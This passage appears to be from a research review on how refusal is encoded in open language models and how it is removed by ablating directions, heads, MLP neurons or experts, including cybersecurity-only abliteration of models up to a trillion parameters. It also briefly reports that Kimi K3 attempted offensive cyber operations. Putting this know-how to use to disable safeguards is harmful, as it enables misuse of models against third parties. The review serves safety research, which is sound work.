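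Even if the refusal decision really is easier to read in larger models, the reason might have nothing to do with refusal. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes for six other safety tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true, on models from five families. Probe error (1 minus the AUC) fell steadily with model size. On the truth task, with a million labelled examples, it was 0.18 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.056 in Qwen2.5 72B. Probes on small models also needed far more examples. To get halfway from chance to its best performance, the probe needed about 8,200 examples on the 0.5B model and about 240 on the 72B model. Wu and Wei used base models, which have had no chat training, and deliberately hard examples, so their numbers don't carry over to Kwon's test. But Kwon's test used only 50 to 70 requests per model, and with so few we would expect almost any property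 to be easier to read in a larger model.

The gap between the two methods doesn't grow with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it is 0.08, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.10, and its rank correlation with size is zero. The two larger gaps come from models tested on 70 requests and the two smaller ones from models tested on 50, so the number of examples may matter more than the number of parameters. Kwon gives a confidence interval for the gap only at 1.5B, and it is wide, from 0.05 to 0.33.

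Kwon calls the result a "within-family scale law" because the full probe beats the best single direction at every size. The gap between them stays about the same, which, taken at face value, means that refusal is distributed at every size. If refusal became more distributed as models grew, the gap would widen.

The pattern may not hold outside Qwen either. In SmolLM2 1.7B, from Hugging Face, the single direction did slightly better than the full probe. SmolLM2 refused only 63% of plain harmful requests, and Kwon suggests that a weakly enforced refusal may not need a distributed representation. If so, the strength of safety training would matter rather than model size, but Kwon didn't test this. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model from Microsoft, refused 43 requests and answered only 7, too few for a reliable comparison.

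### A full probe also reads one direction

The gap is weak evidence that refusal is distributed at all. A linear probe multiplies an activation x by its weights w and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

This measures how far x lies along w, so the full probe also reads a single direction. The probe chooses that direction through training, so it can learn to cancel variation unrelated to refusal, which the averaging in difference-in-means does not account for.

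Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. The second is 4 or −4, depending on the topic of the request. The first equals the second plus 1 if the model refuses, and the second minus 1 if it answers. The refused requests are then at (5, 4) and (−3, −4), and the answered ones at (3, 4) and (−5, −4). The difference in means is (2, 0), which uses only the first coordinate. It scores the refused request higher in three of the four pairs of one refused and one answered request, for an AUC of 0.75. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the topic and gets an AUC of 1, so a single direction separates the groups perfectly despite the gap of 0.25 between the two AUCs.

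Kwon's second piece of evidence has a similar weakness. In the 1.5B model, the first three principal components gave an AUC of 0.74, and reaching 0.84 took about 30. Principal components are ranked by how much activations vary along them, so a refusal signal along a single direction could be spread over many components if activations vary little in that direction. Kwon treats this analysis as exploratory because it uses 70 requests.

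### Silencing attention heads and layers

Kwon tested whether refusal in Qwen2.5 1.5B depends on any particular part of the network. The model has 336 attention heads, 12 in each of its 28 layers. Silencing them one at a time never changed the refusal rate, and silencing all the heads in layer 12 also left it at 100%.

A result of zero everywhere can mean that the intervention isn't working, so Kwon confirmed that it changed the model's scores for the next token. Silencing the first attention layer, or all the attention layers, did bring the refusal score to zero, but the model was producing gibberish. Kwon noticed this only by reading the text, because the refusal score came from a search for stock refusal phrases.

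The same negative result held in Phi-3-medium, a 14B model with heavy safety training, though the test was coarser. Kwon silenced whole attention layers instead of single heads, and used 16 requests that the model normally refuses. Of the 40 layers, only the first had much effect when silenced. Refusal fell from 100% to 69%, and the text became more repetitive. With so few requests, the test had about a 19% chance of missing a layer whose removal ends refusal for one request in ten.

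These tests show that no single head in the 1.5B model is necessary for refusal, but a head can contribute without being necessary. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate for the loss of single heads, though usually only in part. Silencing heads in groups avoids some of this compensation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama 3 began answering harmful requests after losing 50 selected heads, while Qwen became vague. With 200 heads silenced, Qwen claimed not to understand the request in 46% of its replies.

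Other families may also rely more on particular heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) raised attack success on Llama 2 7B from 4% to 64% by ablating one head. That ablation changed how the head distributes its attention, while Kwon set the head's output to zero, so the difference in results could come from the model or the method.

### The MLP neurons left untested

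Kwon did not ablate MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and says either could still hold a compact refusal mechanism. The MLP blocks are a likely place to look. In weight-transplant experiments on two model families, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the transferred refusal behaviour came mostly from the MLP blocks, particularly those in layers 8 to 11.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) silenced 0.1% of the MLP neurons in each of eight chat models and measured refusal on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

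| Model | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 8 |

Refusal fell in every model, and it didn't get harder to remove as models got larger. It was hardest to remove from the 3B model in both families. Because 0.1% of a larger network is more neurons, the table can't show whether the number of neurons needed to remove refusal grows with size.

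The results seem to show the compact mechanism that Kwon didn't find among the attention heads, but they overstate how much refusal was lost because Herring and colleagues also scored refusal by searching for phrases. Harmfulness scores from a language model grader rose by an average of only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Many of the Llama answers that no longer contained a refusal phrase were therefore probably not harmful.

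*Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 50 neurons stopped the model from using its stock refusals, but it still warned about harm in other words. With more than 200 neurons ablated, it argued against the harmful premise. A small set of neurons may therefore control the usual wording of a refusal without controlling whether the model helps.

### Reading a decision and controlling it

Kwon also tested whether the direction that best separated refused from answered requests could control refusal. Kwon gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a stronger, more cooperative opening that made it answer nearly everything, then added the direction. Refusal returned in at most 7% of cases at layer 12, and never at layer 27, where the direction had best separated the two groups.

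A probe can succeed where steering fails because a model may record information that it doesn't use. Suppose one coordinate triggers refusal and another copies it, but no later layer reads the copy. A probe on the copy would have an AUC of 1, but changing the copy wouldn't affect refusal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found features like this in a task about true and deceptive statements. Changing them altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while changing a smaller set of features affected both. A high AUC therefore doesn't measure how hard refusal is to disable.

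A direction based on harm had more effect in Kwon's steering test. The best setting brought back 83% of refusals of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones.

Kwon had more success with a third vector, the difference between the 1.5B model's average activations at one layer while it was refusing and while the strong opening was making it comply. Adding this vector during compliance raised refusal of new harmful requests from about 0% to 74%, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. In a further test, refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Kwon attributes the success to using the "full multidimensional state" instead of a single direction. But the difference between two averages is itself a single direction, so the result is better evidence that one direction can control refusal in this model than that none can.

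### How one direction can work when no head matters

Wollschläger and colleagues got harmful answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B by ablating a single direction, and Kwon could silence any one of the same model's attention heads without affecting refusal. These results are compatible because many components can write to the same direction. Silencing one component barely weakens the signal, as in the earlier toy model with ten components, but ablating the direction removes every component's contribution.

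There is some evidence that heads contribute together in real models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) silenced the five heads most aligned with a refusal direction in each of three models. This reduced the signal along that direction more than silencing random heads did. The paper does not claim that these heads form the complete mechanism.

The studies also used different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction can reflect harm, refusal or both. Kwon compared harmful requests with one another, and in the 1.5B model the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.06. Kwon's direction distinguishes among harmful requests that the model might either refuse or answer, which is harder than telling a request for malware from one for a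 recipe.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in three models of 7B to 8B parameters. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Adding the direction from the first position made the models judge harmless requests to be harmful, while adding the direction from the second tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement.

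Kwon also set a stricter standard for success, requiring an intervention to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without comparably damaging the model's responses to harmless requests. Arditi's ablation might well have met this standard, since it barely changed general ability, but Kwon didn't test it. Kwon's experiments with directions all tried to restore refusal, while the experiments that tried to remove it targeted attention heads and layers. The conclusion that refusal can't be selectively ablated therefore applies to those components, not to directional ablation.

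In Kwon's study, only the strong opening removed refusal and left the text coherent, and it worked less well on the larger model in each family. Refusal fell to a few percent or less in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, but only to 24% in Qwen2.5 7B and 15% in Phi-3-medium. However, the comparison includes only one model above 4B from each family, and Kwon tested Phi-3-medium on just 40 requests.

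## Removing cybersecurity refusals from 24 open models of up to one trillion parameters

The comparisons by Arditi, Armstrong and others stop at 72 billion parameters, but open models now reach a trillion and more. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that refusals get harder to remove as models grow, but that researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He cites *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, a July 2026 preprint by Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin that covers 24 open models from 0.6 billion parameters up to Kimi K2. Hadetskyi and colleagues found no steady relation between a model's size and how many refusals they could remove.

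### A partial edit for one subject

The team wanted a model that answers cybersecurity requests but still refuses other harmful ones, because security professionals need help with authorised work that looks like hacking. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions from cybersecurity prompts, many in the style of capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then abliterated only some of the layers, and repeated this with more layers, up to 30% of the network.

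Each model's score is its largest drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, with 30% of its layers edited. Based on these scores, the team classified 12 models as susceptible, 7 as partly susceptible and 5 as resistant.

Arditi and colleagues blocked the direction at every layer, so the two studies measure different things. In the earlier toy model with ten components, blocking three would not stop refusal, but blocking all ten would. Such a model would be in the resistant tier even though one direction controls its refusals. The team says much the same about Mistral-Large, the most resistant model it tested. Other tools can remove that model's refusals, but only for every subject at once.

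Cybersecurity may also be unusually easy to separate from other harmful subjects. In five of the models, the cybersecurity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.70 with the directions for those subjects, compared with 0.94 between the directions for violence and illegal goods. Edited models complied with requests that resembled the prompts used to find the direction, and complied less as requests differed more from those prompts. A small drop in refusals could therefore mean that the test requests were a poor match for the prompts.

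### Small models are mostly susceptible and large ones vary

The team concludes that susceptibility to refusal removal depends on the model and not on its size. Refusals fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 but by 0.0 in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. They fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. In Google's Gemma 3 family, they fell by about 48 points in the 1B model and about 13 in the 27B model, yet the 12B model is in a lower tier than either.

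That is a fair description of individual pairs, but sorting the 24 models into three equal groups by total parameters shows some pattern.

| Total parameters | Susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant | Mixture-of-experts models in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 8.2B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12B to 33B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 70B to 1T | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Seven of the eight smallest models are susceptible, compared with five of the other sixteen. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but several share a developer and much of their training. The split is therefore some evidence for Hadley's claim for models below about 10 billion parameters. Above that, size predicts little, and the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are both in the susceptible tier.

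Results for the same model can also vary with the method. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablating the difference-in-means direction hardly affected either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Hadetskyi's team found the 14B model similarly resistant but the 8B model among the most susceptible.

### Training method or developer

The team found that the method of safety training best predicted the size of the drop. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had a median drop of about 30 points (range 22 to 47). Models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, dropped by 5 to 8 points. Two Mistral models with undisclosed training dropped by less than a point.

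The effect of training method is hard to separate from the effect of developer. Every GRPO model in the study is a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and the two models with undisclosed training are the only ones from Mistral. A third method appears only in Google's Gemma models. The DPO group seems to have three models, two of them from Microsoft's Phi family. Anything else that Alibaba or Microsoft does differently, from pre-training data to the wording of refusals, could also explain the result.

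The 5 to 8 points for GRPO don't describe the whole group either, since Qwen3-8B lost 38.9 points and Qwen3-14B lost 1.4. The six Qwen3 models share a training method but fall into all three tiers. The six Llama models, which the team lists under a single combination of methods, also fall into all three. The 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models are susceptible, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick are partly susceptible, and Llama 4 Scout is resistant. The label of the training method therefore doesn't explain the differences within these two families. Experiments that change only the training of otherwise identical models are a better test of its effect.

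### Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes

The other predictor was architecture. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that MLP with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

output = Σ pₑ·fₑ(x)

Here fₑ(x) is expert e's output for the token's vector x, and pₑ is the weight the router gives it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token.

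"Size" is therefore ambiguous for these models. Kimi K2 has eight times as many total parameters as Mistral-Large, but only about as many active parameters as Qwen3-32B. Mistral-Large has the most active parameters of any model in the study. When Wu and Wei tested whether probes could pick out true statements, mixture-of-experts models behaved like dense models somewhat smaller than their total parameter count, but closer to that count than to the active one. Nobody has shown that the same holds for refusal.

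Counting active parameters makes the pattern among small models a little clearer. All five resistant models use at least 14 billion parameters per token, and none of the ten models that use fewer than 10 billion is resistant.

The team reports that mixture-of-experts models resist more on average, and suggests that they spread a richer variety of concepts across their experts. The median drop is higher in dense models, but the two distributions overlap heavily. The tiers barely differ, with four of the nine mixture-of-experts models susceptible and two resistant, compared with eight and three of the fifteen dense models. Six of the eight largest models are mixture-of-experts, compared with one of the eight smallest, so this comparison can't separate any effect of architecture from that of size.

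Of the nine models, the two smallest and the two largest are susceptible, and the five in between are not. Three of the four susceptible models come from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The team puts the two companies' safety training in the same category, so it is again hard to say what makes these models susceptible.

### Is refusal spread more widely at a trillion parameters?

The team also claims that at trillion-parameter scale, the refusal signal is spread so widely over layers and experts that editing a narrow band of middle layers is no longer enough. Their main evidence comes from nine models in which they compared editing the layers with the strongest refusal signal to editing layers spaced evenly through the network. Editing evenly spaced layers worked at least as well in every model, and in the best case reduced refusals by about 70 points more.

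This is reasonable evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a few strong layers, but not that it spreads across more layers as models grow. The models with the biggest gaps included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B as well as Kimi K2, so the even spread helped at 8 billion parameters too. Panickssery and colleagues noted that residual-stream activations tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so choosing layers by signal strength may favour late ones, after the model has largely settled on refusing. An even spread would then work better because it includes earlier layers. The 70-point gap is also hard to reconcile with the tier scores, where Kimi K2's largest drop was 22.8 points and Qwen3-8B's was 38.9. The gap and the tier scores probably come from different sets of prompts.

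*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) examines in more detail where refusal sits, by steering the smaller models GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE away from it. Subtracting a direction from the whole residual stream raised attack success to between 66% and 94% across the three models, so routing tokens to different experts did not protect them. Directions computed from the output of the best single expert reached, on average, 78% of the attack success rate of whole-stream steering when the expert could come from any layer, and 54% when the direction had to come from the layer and token position where whole-stream steering had worked best.

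Both percentages are slightly too high because they divide one attack success rate by another without subtracting the unsteered model's rate, which was already 64% for OLMoE without a system prompt. Subtracting it gives about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the expert from the fixed location had no effect. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly, with part of the signal coming from attention or earlier layers and bypassing the experts. They expect the result to hold for the largest models but did not test any.

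Other researchers have found refusal concentrated in fewer experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22%, and *SafeStart* (2026) lists several further studies in which removing or steering a few experts or routers weakened refusal. Refusal could still be widely spread, since the Qwen3 model kept most of its refusals, but these results cast some doubt on the idea that having many experts protects a model.

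A mixture-of-experts model may also look resistant because an edit missed part of it. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of a 320-billion-parameter model, explains that software written for dense models can skip the experts without reporting an error, leaving most of the parameters that could produce a refusal unedited. Refusals would then fall less, for reasons unrelated to how the model refuses.

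### A model can't lose refusals it never made

If a model initially refuses 30% of requests, its refusal rate can fall by at most 30 percentage points. This limit is especially relevant to Mistral's models. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the unedited Mistral-7B-Instruct complies with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) shows how much the starting point can matter. Halloran ablated one direction from the weights of three chat models and of their reasoning counterparts, which had the same architecture and size. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

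| Model | Before | After | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 38.7 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning counterpart | 81.2 | 70.6 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 9.9 | 88.5 |
| Reasoning counterpart | 45.4 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 22.4 | 58.1 |
| Reasoning counterpart | 39.3 | 26.5 | 12.8 |

In every pair, the model that refused less at the start lost far fewer points. This is only partly because it had fewer refusals to lose, since it also lost a smaller share of them. But the reasoning version of Llama answered more than half of the harmful requests before editing, so the last column alone makes its refusals look more robust than they were.

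The best available figure for Mistral-Large's baseline refusal rate comes from *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested a range of models on 320 plain requests for malware. Mistral-Large refused 32% of them, so the edit could have lowered its refusal rate on those requests by up to 32 points. The drop of exactly 0.0 on Hadetskyi's prompts suggests that either the model refused almost none of them before the edit or the edit had no effect. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

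Li and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B refused 25% of the malware requests and Llama 3 8B refused 54%. If baselines were similar on the prompts used for the tiers, the larger model's refusal rate could drop less than half as much, which could explain its lower tier without any difference in how the two models refuse. Kimi K2's 22.8-point drop may look small for the same reason. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K2's successor, Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If K2 also refused few such requests to begin with, the 22.8-point drop could have removed most of its refusals.

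Baseline refusal rates also depend heavily on how requests are worded. In the tests Hadley describes in CTC Sentinel, 27 models complied with 17% of terrorism-related requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests presented as research. A fairer comparison would use prompts that all the models usually refuse and report what share of its original refusals each model lost.

The team counted refusals by searching for 31 stock phrases, and acknowledges that this can miss less obvious ones. The choice of judge probably matters little for drops of 30 or 40 points. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), all the automatic judges rated directional ablation far more effective than an attack that searches for adversarial text. Small differences between models were less reliable. On the text attack, HarmBench's judge scored Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against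 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool scored Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). People who labelled the same answers found almost no difference. The gap between a model that drops by 5 points and one that drops by 1 could easily come from the choice of judge.

The software that runs a model can also change its measured refusal rate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* scored five edited versions of Gemma 2 27B a second time with the same weights, and refusal rates changed by between −22 and +7 points. The software had skipped a limit that Gemma 2 places on its attention scores. With the limit restored, the changes were between −1 and +5 points.

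### Three sizes of Gemma 4

A comparison within one family avoids some of these problems. *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, a 2026 newsletter post by gustipardo, compares three dense models from Google's Gemma 4 family: E2B and E4B, with about 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, and a 31B model. Within 48 hours of the family's release, third parties had used the same procedure to remove the refusal direction from each model and had published the edited versions. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the original and edited models complied with 100 harmful requests in each of seven languages. The figures are average compliance rates, in percent.

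| Model | Original | Edited | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.1 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 | 68.1 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 64.4 | 51.3 |

After editing, the middle-sized model, E4B, complied most often, but the results fit a levelling-off after E4B as well as they fit a peak. The rise from E2B to E4B is more than three standard errors, even if the seven translations of a request count as a single test. The drop from E4B to 31B is 3.7 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if all 700 answers count as independent, and fewer if a model tends to treat translations of the same request alike. E4B complied more often than the 31B model in four languages and less often in three.

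The author's explanation is that the refusal directions for the seven languages were most alike in E4B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.31 in E2B and 0.27 in the 31B model. Removing the English direction would then do the most damage to the other languages in E4B. But at a similarity of 0.37, removing it takes out only about 14% of the signal along each of the others. If this explanation were right, English should also have been the most compliant language after editing, and it wasn't at any of the three sizes. The directions are also rough estimates, since each one used only 10 harmless prompts.

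This source is weak because it is a newsletter post without peer review and relies on one editing procedure, one automatic judge, one sample of prompts, and models compressed to 4 bits. The author acknowledges most of these limits and calls the explanation post hoc. The size comparison also has gaps. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a 12B model and a 26B mixture-of-experts model that were not included. A 12B result would help show whether compliance peaks or levels off.

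*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports a very different result for the largest of the three, Gemma 4 31B. The model still refused 98% of requests after ablation of its difference-in-means direction, and about 80% after more elaborate direction-based edits. A method that doesn't remove directions reduced refusals to between 21% and 28%, but on a second scoring it changed the model's harmless answers more than the paper's limit allowed. The prompts, judges and procedures differ from those in the newsletter, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap between the two results for this one model is more than twice the gap between the newsletter's smallest and middle models.

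## Models of similar size with different safety training

Some apparent effects of size may come from how developers trained each model to refuse. If so, two models of the same size with different training should differ about as much as a small model and a large one. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that training method was the best predictor of resistance across their 24 models, but most methods were used by only one developer. Studies of models of the same or nearly the same size are a better test.

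### Five pairs of older and newer releases

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* independently tests a claim by the developer of an optimisation-based edit that removing refusal directions worked well on older models but increasingly failed on new ones. It compares an older and a newer model in each of five pairs. In four pairs, the models have 22 to 32 billion parameters and are close in size to each other. In the fifth, the older model has 7 billion parameters and the newer one has 4 billion.

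Every model got the same automated search, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much an edit could change the model's response to harmless prompts. Three kinds of edit removed directions: difference-in-means, a variant that restores the original size of the weights afterwards, and Piras and colleagues' method, which removes several directions together. The small pair also got a fourth direction-based edit. The optimisation-based edit adjusts the weights until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, without estimating a direction.

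Another model, WildGuard, then judged the answers to 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column is an average over methods.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
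| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 (22B), Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair is the clearest example of models of the same size responding very differently to the same edit. Both models have 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, and before editing they refused 83.2% and 84.1% of the prompts. After the edit that restores the magnitude of the weights, the older model refused 3.6% and the newer one 65.0%. After the optimisation-based edit, they refused 13.3% and 10.8%. The newer model's refusals therefore resisted the removal of directions, but not editing in general.

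Architecture could explain part of this gap. OLMo and Gemma models rescale each coordinate of a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so an edit to the block can leave some of the refusal direction behind. For example, if the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited block outputs (0.8, −0.6), the output has no component along that direction. If the model then halves the second coordinate, the stream receives (0.8, −0.3), which has a component of 0.24. Correcting the edit for this rescaling lowered refusal by 3.1 points in the older OLMo model and 7.5 in the newer one. This reduced the difference between them from 61.4 points to 57.0, so most of the gap has some other cause.

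Training may be the cause, but the comparison can't confirm it because the models in each pair also differ in architecture. The newer OLMo model restricts attention to a window of recent tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. In two other pairs, the newer model is built to handle images and has a different mix of attention layers from its predecessor.

### Why the verdict was "not uniformly"

The study's hypothesis was that the newer model of each pair would keep more refusal than its predecessor under every method. This was not true of any of the four larger pairs. It was true of the small pair at first, but when the author repeated the search with a different random seed, the 14.2-point gap after the optimisation-based edit fell to zero.

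Some newer models also started out refusing more. Mistral Small 3.2 refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor before editing but slightly less after the direction-based edits, so its refusals were, if anything, easier to remove. The newer Qwen models started with a similar gap, which accounts for most or all of their extra refusal after those edits.

Whether Gemma 4 seemed harder to edit than Gemma 2 depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than Gemma 2's on 200 requests for malicious code that the author had compiled, but 6.8 points lower on the other 772 prompts, which came from public benchmarks.

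The verdict could also depend on how refusals were counted. The search counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in answers to a separate set of 100 prompts. By that count, Gemma 4 31B still refused 98% of prompts after difference-in-means and 21% to 28% after the optimisation-based edit. On the 972 held-out prompts, the judged rates were 90.1% and 0.6%. In three of the four larger pairs, the phrase counts after the optimisation-based edit moved in the opposite direction from the judged results.

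Random variation between runs is the other problem. The standard deviation of 9.2 points comes from ten model-and-method combinations in the small pair, each searched twice. If this figure applies at every refusal rate, 5 of the 16 differences in the larger pairs exceed twice the noise. But a rate near 0% or 100% has less room to vary than one near 50%. The study therefore also tried a second noise model:

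s = 0.83 × p(1 − p)

Here p is a model's refusal rate and s is the standard deviation of that rate between runs. The value of s is about 4 points at p = 0.05 and about 21 points at p = 0.5. Under this noise model, only one of the 16 differences stands out, the 61.4-point gap in OLMo. Both noise models fit the ten repeated searches about equally well.

"Harder" also means harder for one fixed search. The study's best edited version of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of the prompts, but a version that someone else had published refused only 1.4%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. The study's refusal rates are therefore upper limits on how much refusal a newer model keeps after editing, and the OLMo gap may shrink with a more thorough search.

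### Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters

The same experiment also allows a comparison of sizes, although it was designed to compare releases. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B are from the same family and generation and were tested with the same edits, prompts and judge. The table shows the percentage of the 972 prompts that each model still refused.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
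| None | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 20.6 | 47.4 |
| One direction, original weight size restored | 13.8 | 3.9 |
| Several directions | 12.2 | 42.7 |
| Optimisation-based | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The larger model kept more than twice as much refusal as the smaller one with difference-in-means, but less than a third as much with the variant that restores the weights' size. With the edit that worked best on each model, the two are nearly equal, at 4.7% and 3.9%.

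The two large gaps, 26.8 and 30.5 points, are 2.1 and 2.4 standard deviations under the constant noise of 9.2 points per model, which would be moderate evidence that the larger model is harder to edit. They are only 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations under the second noise model, because the 32B model's refusal rates are close to 50%, where runs vary most.

The weight-restoring edit removes only one direction, after subtracting the part that the direction shares with ordinary harmless prompts. It took Qwen2.5-32B from 76.8% to 3.9%, while removing several directions left it at 42.7%. The poor result from difference-in-means therefore doesn't show that refusal in the 32B model needs several directions.

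### Changing only the refusals a model learns from

Controlled training experiments can separate the effects of safety training from those of model size, which comparisons of released models can't do. Labunets used a single model, OLMo 2 1B, and varied how its training refusals began. He measured the stable rank, which is close to 1 when harmful prompts all shift the activations in the same direction. Refusals that share an opening keep the stable rank low because they push the activations in nearly the same direction during training.

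The benefit of varied refusals depends only on how often the most common opening appears. Suppose 80 training examples include 60 refusals that begin with "I". The matrix of first-token targets has a total squared length of 80, and its strongest direction accounts for 60 of that, so the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33. It stays at 1.33 whether the other 20 refusals share one opening or have 20 different ones. If the 80 examples instead used 16 openings five times each, the stable rank would be 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform training set should therefore make little difference.

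Labunets tested this in two ways without retraining the model. He first paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients (the directions in which training would push the activations) rose with the number of openings and was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. He then chose sets of 80 prompts whose recorded refusals had more or less varied openings. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the model's own activations, and ablating one direction affected them less. But the sets contained different prompts, so they might have differed in other ways too.

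The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and taught copies of the model to refuse them, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He compared the copies at the point in training where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and their refusal dropped less after ablation. The copies had the same size and architecture and were trained on the same questions, so the openings are the most likely cause.

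The experiment doesn't show that varied openings make refusal hard to remove in general. Labunets ablated only one direction and left the removal of several for later work. Ablating a second or third might restore most of the effect. The effect of ablation also changed during fine-tuning and peaked in a narrow window, so the comparison depends on when he stopped training. The released model's refusals used far fewer openings than those in the dataset, so a developer can't assume that varied examples will lead to equally varied refusals.

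*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests this mechanism as a possible reason why Olmo 3.1 32B resists direction-based edits. It is a natural candidate because both studies cover the same model family. However, the 32B comparison didn't measure stable rank, and Labunets's 1B model belongs to the older generation, which was easier to edit.

Labunets also followed the 1B model through its published training stages. Before any chat training, it refused little, and ablating the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly every harmful prompt he tried, and the direction partly controlled those refusals. After preference training, the direction controlled them more strongly, though it had barely moved. Refusal therefore became easier to ablate during post-training, even though the model's size stayed the same. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice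 of What the Model Knows* gives a similar account of OLMo-3 7B. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts before post-training has a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final refusal direction. That is above chance but low, so post-training seems to build most of the refusal direction.

### Safety measures during pre-training

Developers can also put safety data into pre-training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this protects refusal from ablation. They used six versions of SmolLM2 1.7B that another team had pre-trained on different data:

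- an unfiltered mixture of text
- only text that a classifier had rated safe
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- safe and rewritten text plus tags that mark harmful content
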